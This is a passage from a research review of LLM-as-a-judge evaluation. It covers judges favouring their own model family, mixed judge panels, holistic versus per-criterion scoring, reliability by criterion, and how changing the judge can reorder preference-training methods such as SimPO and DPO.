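| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

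If the two judges are equally biased, a score of 37.1% means that a copy wins about 69% of comparisons when its own teacher is the judge and 31% when the other teacher is, so which copy ranks higher depends on the judge.

But leakage didn't appear in every pair. GPT-4o and Llama barely favoured their own students over each other's, perhaps because the two models have similar preferences. All the high leakage scores come from pairs that include Gemini, but each score combines both judges' results, so it doesn't show which judge was biased. Li and colleagues also found that leakage increased with the share of training data that came from the judge, and was greatest in the smallest models they trained.

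These copies learned by imitating a teacher's answers, which could pass on its wording and format directly. A model trained on ratings instead learns which answers the rater prefers, and those may come from other models, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to rating-based training. The risk still remains because such training aims to produce answers that the rater scores highly. MetaAligner, for example, uses GPT-4 as both rater and judge.

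For the team with two fine-tuned copies, the judge's bias may depend on where each copy's training labels came from. If the overall labels and the separate ratings both came from the judge's own model family, the judge may favour both copies, and part of the bias cancels out. If people supplied the overall labels and a GPT model supplied the ratings, a GPT judge may favour the copy trained on the ratings, whether or not multi-dimensional training is better.

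The team could separate these effects by collecting ratings from two families and having both families judge. In this invented example, each cell is the ratings-trained copy's win rate over a copy trained on people's overall labels:

| Source of ratings | Judge from family P | Judge from family Q |
|---|---|---|
| Family P | 60% | 52% |
| Family Q | 51% | 59% |

The ratings-trained copy averages 59.5% when its ratings came from the judge's family and 51.5% when they didn't, so most of its apparent advantage comes from the rater and judge belonging to the same family.

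### What mixed panels can fix

Using judges from several families reduces the effect of any one judge's bias. On LiveCodeBench, Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five judges from different families. The ratio for GPT-5's code fell from 20.2 when GPT-5 judged alone to 4.2 with the panel. For Claude Sonnet 4.5's code, it fell from 1.8 to 1.3. On IFEval, none of the changes was statistically significant.

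The remaining 4.2 can't come mainly from GPT-5's own vote, which matters only when the other four are split evenly. The other judges must also have missed many of its errors. To check for shared mistakes, Pombal and colleagues looked at tests that every model had failed, where the correct verdict is always "fail". The judges still agreed with one another more than chance would predict, so they were wrongly passing some of the same tests, and voting can't correct an error that most of the judges make.

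The paper also claims that including high-quality judges is the main way to make a panel less biased. Its regression doesn't support this, because it predicts the average of the members' individual ratios, not the ratio of the panel's vote, and because more accurate judges had higher ratios.

A panel that includes every competing model isn't neutral either, because some judges favour themselves more than others. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Sol finished fourth with an average rank of 4.30, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 4.39. Removing each model's verdicts on its own answers changes these averages to roughly 4.67 and 4.47, which puts Claude Sonnet 5 ahead. A better rule is to exclude any judge from the same family as either competitor, or as any model that supplied either competitor's training data. That leaves fewer judges, and not all developers disclose where their training data came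 from.

Awuni and colleagues found that a panel in which one judge came from the same model family as one of the competitors reached a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Not all of these differences are due to family preference, because the judges were so sensitive to order that almost any change to the panel would have altered some close results.

Another option is to drop criteria on which judges disagree. This reduced self-preference on IFEval, but on an alignment benchmark it could remove the hardest questions about honesty or harm.

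Panels that mix model families also don't remove biases that all language models share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared LLM judges' and people's ratings of how verbose models were. The judges' ratings correlated with response length at 0.87, and people's ratings of the same samples at 0.44. Adding another family to the panel won't correct a difference like this if its judges also treat length as verbosity.

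## Which kind of scoring agrees better with human judgment?

Neither kind of scoring consistently agrees better with human judgment. Overall scoring came closer to expert scores in a test on essays and harmful responses. Per-criterion scoring agreed more closely with legal experts, and it helped weaker judges pick the correct answer to maths and coding questions. However, most of these studies changed more than the scoring format, so other changes may explain part of each difference.

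### Agreement with whom?

"Human judgment" can mean a user's overall preference, a rater's score on one criterion, or an expert's verdict on whether a response is right. These can conflict. Of the first section's two answers about ibuprofen and warfarin, many users might prefer response A because it answers the question. A rater who scores honesty would mark it down for the invented medical records. A pharmacist might also reject it because the model recommends paracetamol to someone whose history it doesn't know. An overall judge that picks A would then agree with those users but not with the pharmacist.

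A per-criterion judge could match human raters on every criterion and still fail to predict which response users prefer, if researchers combine its scores using weights that don't match the users' priorities. An overall verdict can't be compared with human ratings of a single criterion, such as honesty, because it doesn't score criteria separately. A fair test of the two formats must use the same responses, include the same information in both prompts, and compare the results with the same human judgments. Few studies do all of this.

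### Splitting up a rubric

In a study for the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of grading single responses against a rubric. In the simplest, the judge reads the whole rubric and returns one score. Two others split the rubric up:

- **Criteria decomposition:** a language model turns the rubric into a tree of smaller criteria, and a program combines the scores on them. It uses weights fitted to 85 synthetic examples.
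- **List of items:** the judge checks one required item per call and answers yes or no, and a program adds up the results.

(The last two methods rewrite or tune the prompt instead of changing what the judge scores. They did no better than the simplest method in most cases, and sometimes much worse.)

The researchers always measured error as the average distance from an expert score, expressed as a share of the scale, so a one-point miss on a scale from 0 to 3 counts as 0.33. Each cell below gives the error for the single overall score, then for the split rubric. Dev and colleagues used decomposition for the essays and harmful responses, and lists of items for the other two benchmarks.

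| Judge | School essays | Harmful responses | Biology answers | DNA-ordering tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134, 0.136 | 0.098, 0.235 | 0.120, 0.144 | 0.038, 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119, 0.155 | 0.105, 0.196 | 0.131, 0.146 | 0.045, 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128, 0.142 | 0.114, 0.218 | 0.152, 0.136 | 0.041, 0.086 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129, 0.167 | 0.146, 0.251 | 0.175, 0.148 | 0.105, 0.131 |
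| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136, 0.180 | 0.133, 0.387 | 0.263, 0.155 | 0.060, 0.081 |

The overall score had the lower error in 17 of 20 cases. On the essays, it also came closer to the experts' scores than three people without advanced writing expertise, whose error was 0.159. The three exceptions were all smaller models grading biology answers, where the rubric could list up to 22 items. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to keep track of many criteria at once. With only 48 biology answers, though, the margins of error overlap.

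The study's headline result, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from comparing these judges' overall scores with those of weaker models that used the same format. It therefore mainly reflects a better choice of judge and doesn't measure the advantage of overall scoring over a split rubric.

The gap is largest on harmful responses, and part of it may come from how the scores combine. Three people each voted on whether a response carried out the harmful request, and the label is the number of yes votes, from 0 to 3. If people usually agree, most labels are 0 or 3. A weighted average of nine smaller scores reaches either end of its scale only if all nine do. If a fully harmful response gets 80% of the points, that counts as an error of 0.2, even though the response still ranks far above any refusal. Dev and colleagues also suspect that the fitted weights suited the synthetic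 examples better than the real ones. Their result is therefore good evidence against this way of decomposing a rubric, but weaker evidence against scoring helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty separately.

### One grade or several for an essay

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested five open-weight judges on about 40,000 student essays. It measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa in which large disagreements count for more. The best judge, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 0.60 on overall grades. It averaged only 0.32 on ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners with separate scores for six traits, and 0.41 on DREsS, which has three.

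This looks like a clear win for overall scoring, but the overall grades came from one set of essays and the trait scores from two others, with different students, raters and scales. Much of the gap on ELLIPSE also comes from strictness. If $s_h$ and $s_j$ are the standard deviations of the human and judge scores, $s_{hj}$ is their covariance, and $m_h$ and $m_j$ are their averages, then

$$\kappa_w = \frac{2 s_{hj}}{s_h^2 + s_j^2 + (m_h - m_j)^2}$$

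The last term in the denominator lowers kappa whenever the judge is stricter or more lenient than people on average. On grammar, Llama scored essays 1.04 points too low on a five-point scale, and kappa was 0.20. Without that term, the published figures give about 0.49. The same correction raises the average kappa across the six traits from 0.32 to about 0.50. Kappa for the overall grades stays at 0.60 because Llama was almost exactly as strict as the human graders on those. On DREsS, the correction raises the average only from 0.41 to about 0.46.

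A constant offset would cancel out in a comparison of two fine-tuned copies, so the lower figure understates how useful the trait scores would be for that purpose. Kucia and colleagues recommend estimating the offset from a small sample of human scores and correcting for it. On ELLIPSE, five essays were usually enough to detect the offset.

The best prompt depended on the scoring format. Adding full descriptions of each score level raised Llama's agreement on overall grades from 0.53 to 0.60 but lowered it on the ELLIPSE traits from 0.32 to 0.24. Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of several traits interfere with each other. Comparing the formats with only one style of prompt may therefore favor one of them.

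### Law, maths and code

The largest reported gain for per-criterion scoring comes from legal questions. *Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) presents DeCE, a method in which a language model extracts criteria from a reference answer that sets out what a good response must contain. The model then scores precision (whether the response is accurate and relevant) separately from recall (how many of the required points it covers). These scores correlated with expert judgments at 0.78, compared with 0.35 for a single score from a language model. Experts had to revise only about 12% of the extracted criteria.

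If the judge that gave a single score had no access to the gold answer, this comparison changes both the scoring method and the information the judge has. The criteria let a judge check whether a response cites the right statute without having to know the law. Zheng and colleagues' test on maths questions showed how much a reference answer can help even when the score isn't split into criteria.

Scoring recall and precision separately showed that general-purpose models did better on recall and specialised models did better on precision, a difference that a single score would have hidden. A law firm worried about invented citations might choose a different model from one worried about missing an argument.

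He, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process*, tried combining the two kinds of scoring. Their system, DualJudge, gives each response a direct overall score and a second score built from criteria. For the second score, the judge states how much more important one criterion is than another, for every pair of criteria, and a calculation turns these statements into weights. The statements can contradict each other. If accuracy is three times as important as clarity, and clarity twice as important as style, then accuracy should be six times as important as style. The consistency ratio, $CR$, measures how far the judge departs from this rule, and the final score is

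$$S = \alpha S_{\text{criteria}} + (1-\alpha) S_{\text{direct}}, \qquad \alpha = e^{-7\,CR}$$

When the statements are perfectly consistent, the criteria get all the weight. At 0.15, the highest ratio the researchers accept, the criteria get 35% of the weight and the direct score gets 65%.

He and colleagues tested four judges on 620 pairs from JudgeBench. The table gives the share of correct verdicts on two scales, first for direct scoring and then for the combination with standard weights.

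| Judge | Scale of 1 to 10 | Scale of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 69.8%, 77.0% | 71.8%, 78.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 75.8%, 82.1% | 75.0%, 78.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 82.7%, 84.1% | 81.9%, 84.7% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 87.4%, 87.2% | 85.7%, 87.0% |

Judges that were better at direct scoring tended to gain less from criteria-based scoring. Criteria-based scoring didn't beat direct scoring in every setting, despite the abstract's claim that it does so consistently. On the longer scale, using it alone with standard weights lowered Qwen3.5 9B's accuracy from 82.7% to 81.4%.

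Tie-breaking may account for some of the gains. Direct scores are whole numbers, so two responses can easily tie, while weighted scores rarely do. In an example from the paper, direct scoring ended in a tie and scoring by criteria produced a winner. If ties count as errors, even breaking them at random would improve accuracy, because half would be settled correctly. But the shorter scale should produce more ties, and direct scoring's accuracy was less than two points lower on that scale for three judges and higher for the fourth. Ties are therefore unlikely to explain a gain of seven points.

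JudgeBench's labels record which answer is correct, so these results don't show whether DualJudge would predict people's preferences better. Search evaluation comes closer to testing agreement with people's overall judgments. In *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, Farzi and Dietz (2025) had an LLM judge grade each passage on four criteria in separate calls, then use the passage and its four grades to decide how relevant it was. They report that the resulting ranking of search systems was closer to human assessors' ranking than the one produced by direct grading. Because the final call uses both the passage and the grades, this method also combines per-criterion and overall scoring.

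### Separate or joint calls?

A team that wants a score for each criterion can have the judge score each one in a separate call or all of them in a single call. Rao and Callison-Burch tested both formats on nine sets of human-labelled responses, including essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers. Three LLM judges gave about 5,000 verdicts each, and each criterion had the same wording in both formats. Neither format was consistently more accurate. Of the 27 comparisons, 16 met their standard for parity, 7 were inconclusive and 4 showed a significant difference, 2 in favour of each format.

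| Judge | Joint minus separate accuracy, all nine sets | The same without ELLIPSE | Verdicts that differed between formats | Verdicts that differed when a joint call was repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +1.5 points | −0.5 points | 24.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +1.4 points | −0.7 points | 11.6% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +0.3 points | +1.2 points | 22.6% | 12.1% |

The repeat covered only about a tenth of the responses, but on those, too, changing the format altered more verdicts than repeating the same request did. An earlier section called this effect rubric interference. Here, verdicts moved towards the human labels about as often as away from them. The runs took place eight days apart, so an unannounced model update could have caused some of the differences.

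The two gains for joint calls were both on ELLIPSE, at about six points each. They seem to come partly from milder scoring, since Luna's scores were 1.28 levels below the human labels in separate calls and 1.05 below in joint calls. In joint calls, Luna's accuracy rose from 13% to 31% on syntax but fell from 45% to 33% on cohesion.

Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek, because most of the expense came from text that the judge generates for every criterion in either format.

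Rao and Callison-Burch didn't test overall scoring, but their experiment also shows that agreement between judges can be misleading. On all seven sets with graded scales, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. For HelpSteer2's assistant replies, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and people. (These averages include Jev, a classifier-like model that returns probabilities and no text.) The judges may share an error, such as being too strict, or the human labels may be noisy. In either case, agreement between two judges is weak evidence that people would agree with them.

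On the same dataset, a rule that gives every reply the same scores without reading it matched the human labels 60.0% of the time. The three LLM judges matched them between 39% and 55% of the time in separate calls, and both versions of Jev also did worse than the rule. Perplexity's Decider, another classifier-like model, reached 63.1%, but its training data included HelpSteer2's ratings. The rule does well because many replies have the same human scores, but it can't be used to determine which of two copies is better. Exact matches are therefore a poor way to choose a judge for comparing training methods.

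### How reliability varies by criterion

A judge can be dependable on one criterion and erratic on the next. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, studied this with a method from educational testing. Seven judges scored the same responses under the original prompt and under versions with typing errors, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. A statistical model then estimated a hidden quality for each response from these scores. The reliability of a judge on a criterion is

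$$\rho = \frac{\text{variance of the quality estimates}}{\text{variance of the quality estimates} + \text{average squared uncertainty}}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.7, then 70% of the variation reflects differences between responses and the rest is measurement error. Choi and colleagues treat 0.7 as acceptable. They also measured how far the spread of estimated quality differed from the spread estimated from human ratings, with 0 for an identical distribution. The results for HelpSteer2 were:

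| Criterion | Reliability, lowest to highest judge | Judges at 0.7 or above | Distance from human distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 0.77 to 0.89 | 7 of 7 | 0.28 to 0.46 |
| Verbosity | 0.74 to 0.87 | 7 of 7 | 0.17 to 0.53 |
| Helpfulness | 0.64 to 0.86 | 4 of 7 | 0.30 to 0.33 |
| Correctness | 0.54 to 0.76 | 3 of 7 | 0.28 to 0.34 |
| Coherence | 0.40 to 0.68 | 0 of 7 | 0.15 to 0.29 |

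The judges scored complexity and length more reliably than correctness, though correctness matters more for most claims about alignment. A team that compares its judge's verbosity scores with human scores learns little about how reliable the judge's correctness scores are.

Coherence had the lowest reliability but the closest match to the distribution of human scores. This is possible because the distance between distributions doesn't depend on which response got which score. A judge could give the right number of high and low scores but to the wrong responses, so a small distance doesn't prove that a judge agrees with people.

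Low reliability can come from the replies or the scale, not just the judge. If nearly all the replies are coherent, even a perfect judge has few differences to measure, which is the same problem Zhu found with Cronbach's alpha. When Choi and colleagues replaced a three-point scale for the naturalness of dialogue with a five-point one, reliability rose from 0.57–0.87 to 0.91–0.95.

### Why might separate criteria help?

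When per-criterion scoring agrees better with people, there are at least three possible reasons. A narrow question may be easier to answer, the criteria may add information, or combining several scores may average out random errors.

Averaging alone can account for only a limited gain. Suppose an overall score correlates with human judgment at $r$, and two runs of the same judge correlate with each other at $q$. The average of $K$ runs then correlates with human judgment at

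$$r_K = r\sqrt{\frac{K}{1+(K-1)q}}$$

If $r$ is 0.50 and $q$ is 0.70, averaging four runs raises the correlation to 0.57. No number of runs can raise it above $r/\sqrt{q}$. Averaging could raise Yu and colleagues' correlation from 0.35 to 0.78 only if $q$ were about 0.2 or lower, meaning that the judge's single score would change a lot when repeated. A usable judge is unlikely to be that inconsistent, so most of the gain on legal questions probably comes from information or narrower questions.

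In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, separate calls were no more accurate than joint calls with the same criteria, which suggests that narrower questions don't help current judges much. However, the judges had to explain every verdict in both formats, which may have led them to consider each criterion separately even in joint calls. Smaller models seem to benefit more from narrower questions, as in the RAND biology test. Added information is therefore the most likely main cause of the gain in law, although only a test that gave both judges the gold answer could confirm this.

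A team could measure all three effects on its own data by starting with an overall prompt that contains no criteria and changing one thing at a time:

| Change | Effect that it measures |
|---|---|
| Add the criteria to the overall prompt | Information |
| Run this prompt once for each criterion and average the overall scores | Averaging |
| Ask about only one criterion in each call | Narrower questions |

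Neither Dev and colleagues nor He and colleagues report the averaging step, so their comparisons give one format more calls than the other.

### Qualities that no list names

An overall judge can react to anything in the response, an advantage that better criteria can reduce but never remove. Suppose that in 15 of 100 comparisons, users' preferences depend on something the criteria leave out, such as a patronising tone. Even a per-criterion judge that makes no mistakes can only guess on those 15, so it will match the users about 92 or 93 times. An overall judge that notices the tone and errs in five comparisons will match them 95 times. He and colleagues warn that incomplete criteria can systematically bias the scores from their own method.

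People also apply standards that nobody has written down. Teachers who grade learners' essays adjust their expectations to the students' age and background, and Kucia and colleagues suggest that their judges were too strict on grammar because the prompts left this context out. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect a similar cause for low scores across several datasets. An overall judge may lack the same context, so the remedy with either format is to show the judge examples of human scores or describe the readers.

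The same openness lets an overall judge reward qualities that weren't meant to count. In Kucia and colleagues' overall grades, human scores correlated with essay length at 0.71 and Llama's at 0.47. They interpret this gap as a sign that the model followed the rubric more closely than people did. But longer essays may also have been better, and the correlations can't show which explanation is right. If the human graders did overvalue length, a judge would have to overvalue it too in order to agree with them more often.

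### General chat, safety and questions with a right answer

The evidence for scoring by criteria is strongest where a response can be right or wrong and the criteria help the judge decide which. These cases are legal answers with a reference, long lists of required facts and, for weaker judges, maths and code. Strong judges gain less from criteria, and Qwen3.5 35B did about as well with a direct score.

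Few studies directly compare the two kinds of scoring on general chat. Reward models trained on averaged ratings had a small advantage in Cui and colleagues' test, but side-by-side scoring may have caused it. An overall verdict is the more direct measure when the claim is that users will prefer a model. If the claim concerns one quality, the team needs a score for that quality and a human check of it, because reliability on one criterion doesn't carry over to another.

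In the RAND result on harmful responses, the overall score records only whether the response carried out the harmful request. For a claim about helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, this is already per-criterion scoring. The result supports using one clear question about harm rather than nine smaller ones, but it gives no reason to infer safety from a verdict on which response is better overall. On HealthBench, switching between separate and joint calls changed each judge's accuracy by half a point or less.

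None of these studies compares the formats on honesty as a separate quality. Some parts of honesty are as easy to check as a legal citation. For example, the researchers who write a test know whether the model had access to a user's medical records, and they can tell the judge. It is much harder to determine whether a model expressed the right amount of doubt about a drug interaction, and two pharmacists might score it differently.

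## Can a different judge reverse which method looks better?

A different judge can reverse which of two methods looks better, as it has in several published comparisons. Most of these reversals involve methods of similar quality, or a judge that scores one method's style higher than other judges do. Large leads usually remain when the judge changes. In the most extreme case, eight training methods all fell below the model they started from, but other things besides the judge may also have changed.

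### Eight training methods under a new judge

In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) compared methods for training on preference pairs. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on example conversations to produce a supervised baseline, then used each method to train a separate copy of it on preferences from UltraFeedback. One method, DPO, rewards a model for making the preferred response more likely than the rejected one, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. Their own method, SimPO, needs no frozen copy. It compares the two responses' average log probability per token, which reduces the incentive to write longer answers, and requires the preferred response to lead by a set margin. With GPT-4 Turbo as the Arena-Hard judge, every method beat the baseline and SimPO came first.

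Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, considered using Arena-Hard to test their own variant of DPO, but OpenAI had retired the original judge. They took the models that Meng and colleagues had released and scored them with GPT-4.1 instead. All eight methods now came out below the baseline. The table gives the scores in percent:

| Model | GPT-4 Turbo, original prompts | GPT-4.1, original prompts | GPT-4.1, version 2.0 prompts |
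|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 3.3 | 26.4 | 9.2 |
| CPO | 5.8 | 22.4 | 7.4 |
| SimPO | 23.4 | 20.1 | 1.8 |
| DPO | 15.9 | 16.3 | 2.3 |
| R-DPO | 17.2 | 14.5 | 1.4 |
| IPO | 17.8 | 13.4 | 1.4 |
| ORPO | 10.8 | 12.4 | 1.1 |
| KTO | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.7 |
| SLiC-HF | 6.0 | 7.7 | 0.5 |

On the original prompts, the baseline moved from last place to first. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because the baseline's 95% interval under GPT-4.1 (24.5 to 28.1) doesn't overlap with any other model's. The two rankings are almost uncorrelated (Kendall's tau of −0.06).

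However, nearly all of the reordering comes from two models. The baseline gained 23.1 points and CPO gained 16.6, while the other seven scores moved by at most 4.4. On these prompts, both judges rank SimPO first among those seven, ahead of DPO, and DPO ahead of KTO. Tau for the seven is 0.62.

This pattern is hard to explain by a preference of GPT-4.1. If it were simply more lenient towards weak models, SLiC-HF should have gained as much as CPO, since their original scores were almost equal. A preference for long answers might help CPO, whose responses were on average 50% longer than SimPO's in Meng and colleagues' tests, but it wouldn't obviously help the baseline. GPT-4 Turbo may have favoured models trained on UltraFeedback, because GPT-4 supplied the ratings. That could have lowered the baseline's score in 2024, but it wouldn't explain CPO's gain, because CPO was trained on the same ratings.

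The answers may also have changed. Qu and colleagues kept the original prompts and the original opponent, GPT-4-0314, but their description of the test omits how they generated the answers and whether the scores include style control. If they generated new answers, a different chat format or length limit could have helped some models and hurt others. The version 2.0 results don't settle this because they come from the same released models, so a problem with the baseline's or CPO's answers could affect both tests. Version 2.0 also changed the prompts and the opponent, and seven of its nine scores are below 2.5%, which makes the methods hard to compare.

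The re-scoring therefore shows that an Arena-Hard result can fail to reproduce, but it doesn't prove that the judge was the cause. If the original answers still exist, GPT-4.1 could judge them to test this. A baseline score near 3% would suggest that the difference came from how the answers were generated, while a score near 26% would suggest that it came from the judge.

Qu and colleagues left Arena-Hard out of their main results and relied on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, where most preference-trained models beat the baseline. They disclosed the awkward result but didn't score their own method on Arena-Hard, so readers can't tell whether it would beat the baseline there. They dropped Arena-Hard because its judge model had been retired. Meng and colleagues list the same model as the standard judge for AlpacaEval 2, so Qu and colleagues must have run AlpacaEval 2 before the retirement or used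 a substitute.

Meng and colleagues' own paper contains a less dramatic change of judge. They had both GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo rate their models on MT-Bench, with these results for four of the models built from Llama-3-8B:

| Judge | Supervised baseline | DPO | KTO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.2 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4 | 6.6 | 7.7 | 7.8 | 7.7 |

Both judges put the baseline last, at least 0.4 points behind every method tested. At the top, GPT-4 Turbo placed SimPO 0.3 points ahead of KTO, while GPT-4 placed KTO 0.1 points ahead of SimPO. When training started from Meta's finished chat model instead, the judges also disagreed about whether SimPO beat the starting model. GPT-4 Turbo rated SimPO higher, 7.0 to 6.9, while GPT-4 rated the starting model higher, 8.1 to 8.0. Gaps this small may be due to chance, as Meng and colleagues warn, because each model has only 160 ratings.

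The table also shows why a leaderboard can't mix scores from different judges. GPT-4 gave the baseline 6.6 and GPT-4 Turbo gave SimPO the same score, although both judges preferred SimPO to the baseline.

### The same answers under different judges

To isolate the effect of the judge, a researcher has to keep the answers fixed. Yorke did this with two models' answers to the 500 hard prompts in Arena-Hard v2.0. GPT-4.1 mini was the tested model and o3-mini the baseline. She changed the judge's instructions or the judge itself, and counted how many prompts switched among win, tie and loss:

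| Change from the default setup | Prompts with a different outcome | Change in overall score |
|---|---|---|
| None (the same setup run again) | 21.2% | About 1 point |
| Criteria that put accuracy first | 26.9% | 0.5 points lower |
| Verdict label only, with no reasoning | 41.6% | 4.1 points lower |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 0.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of GPT-4.1 | 35.0% | 4.0 points lower |

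Most of the 26.9% for the accuracy-first criteria reflects instability that also appears when the same setup is rerun. Yorke subtracts the average rate at which the two setups disagree with their own reruns, which leaves 6.7 percentage points. A similar subtraction for Gemini leaves 19.0 points, about half of the changes.

Gemini changed more outcomes than Claude but moved the score far less, because the score depends on the direction of the changes. Suppose 190 of 500 prompts change, each by half a win, such as from a tie to a win. If 95 move towards each model, the score stays the same. If 114 move towards one model and 76 towards the other, a 60–40 split, the score shifts by 3.8 points, which is enough to turn 52% into about 48%.

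Something similar happened when Yorke asked GPT-4.1 for a verdict label alone. GPT-4.1 mini's score fell from 53.5 to 49.4, which took it from narrowly ahead of o3-mini to narrowly behind, although the judge was the same model. Direct reversals accounted for only 4.0% of prompts. Most of the changes came from extra ties, whose share rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. (The label-only instructions also dropped the step in which the judge writes its own answer, so the missing reasoning may not be the whole cause.)

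Even the scoring rule could change the apparent winner. When Yorke scored an earlier run of the default setup with Arena-Hard's triple weights and style control instead of her evenly spaced scale, GPT-4.1 mini received 48.0%, with a 90% interval from 46.3% to 50.3%. The two models are so close that reasonable choices can put either one ahead.

Yorke's comparisons between judge models are less reliable than her comparisons between instructions. She ran Gemini and Claude once each, in May 2026. She measured GPT-4.1's instability by repeating its May run in August, but the model name she used may have pointed to an updated version. The providers' software and settings also differed. Her experiment covers only one pair of models, so it can't show how often a new judge would reorder a longer list.

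### Five judges and nine systems

Han and Kim tested this with nine systems from Chatbot Arena. Before collecting the verdicts they analysed, they registered the prediction that judges would rank the systems much as people do, despite disagreeing with them on single comparisons. The prediction required a median tau above 0.8, but they found 0.67.

The table's fourth column covers the 23 pairs of systems for which the human votes showed a statistically significant winner. It gives the number of pairs where the judge and the humans favored the same system, out of those where the judge's result was also significant.

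| Judge | Tau with human ranking | Pairs in the wrong order, out of 36 | Correct conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 | 7 of 14 |

GPT-6 Luna's conclusions were no more accurate than chance. Han and Kim ran it with reasoning turned off and can't say whether this caused the poor result. The lack of reasoning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Claude Haiku 4.5 also ran without reasoning and came close to the human ranking.

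How each judge treated different companies' systems is a better clue. Luna scored Anthropic's systems 24.5 points higher than human voters did and Google's 11.4 points lower. The voters placed a Google system first and three Anthropic systems last, so Luna's preferences went against the human ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 also rated Anthropic's systems higher than the voters did. Both ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while the voters ranked it seventh.

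Haiku and Flash-Lite differed from the voters too, but in the opposite direction. They scored Anthropic's systems 10 to 11 points lower than people did and Google's 13 to 16 points higher. This exaggerated the gaps in the human ranking but left the order mostly unchanged. The judges could have a bias that happened to match the voters' taste, in which case they might do worse on a different set of systems. They could also be more consistent than the voters, since random variation in human votes pulls win rates towards 50%.

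Collecting more verdicts didn't fix a judge whose preferences differed from the voters'. Han and Kim drew repeated samples of 25, 50 and 100 comparisons for the 23 pairs in which voters chose one system at least 60% of the time. They checked how many comparisons a judge needed to identify the voters' favourite in 95% of samples. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 for 22 of the pairs. Opus fell short of 95% on 8 pairs and Luna on 16, even at the largest sample size available.

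These results don't show that Haiku judges quality better than Opus, because the human standard in each comparison was one user's preference. Han and Kim suggest that larger models might give correctness more weight than users do, but they didn't test this. They also excluded comparisons that users had called a tie, and used the same prompt for every judge.

### What a second provider's judge adds

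A team without human ratings might repeat its comparison with a judge from another company and trust the result if both judges agree. Han and Kim tested this with the three low-cost judges, Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna. On average, 80% of a single judge's significant conclusions were right, compared with 90% of the conclusions two judges shared.

The whole improvement came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Haiku and Flash-Lite reached the same 23 conclusions together as they did separately, including the same wrong one. When either of them had to agree with Luna, only 8 of the 23 comparisons still had a conclusion, and 7 of those were right. This would be a large gain for a team that had started with Luna, from 7 correct conclusions out of 14 to 7 out of 8, but a team that had started with Haiku would have lost 15 correct conclusions without removing its one wrong one.

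Without human ratings, neither team would know which situation it was in. Disagreement between the judges is more useful than agreement, because it shows that at least one of them can't be trusted on that comparison.

Larger panels don't remove the problem. A majority vote of all five judges had a tau of 0.78, below those of the best two judges on their own. Han and Kim also cite an analysis by the Arena team in which twelve judges compared responses from 2026. Even when all twelve picked the same response, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

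Some of that disagreement probably comes from unusual votes. In Han and Kim's data, the three low-cost judges all contradicted the voter in 15.8% of comparisons where none of them called a tie. If their disagreements were independent, the figure would be 3.5%. Shared bias would produce this pattern, but so would a voter who picked a response that most people would reject. When Han and Kim combined the votes for each pair of systems, the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion out of 23, which suggests unusual votes explain a good part of the pattern.

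The study is small, and its finding about replication depends on one poorly aligned judge. Han and Kim planned a sixth judge, an open-weight model, but dropped it for practical reasons after seeing some of the results. Systems from different companies differ in tone and formatting, perhaps more than two fine-tuned copies of one base model do. Judges' preferences between companies' systems may therefore matter less when a team compares training methods.

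### Results that survived a change of judge

Other researchers have found more stable rankings. In their prediction, Han and Kim restated a common reading of JuStRank, a 2025 benchmark by Gera and colleagues that evaluates 48 judge setups by how well their system rankings match a human leaderboard. As they describe it, a judge may not be equally good at single verdicts and at ranking systems.

Han and Kim's results are consistent with this. Haiku and Flash-Lite had low agreement on single verdicts but produced good rankings, as JuStRank would suggest. Han and Kim's study also shows that this pattern isn't guaranteed for every judge. JuStRank's human standard is a leaderboard, while Han and Kim's is votes on the same responses that the judges saw.

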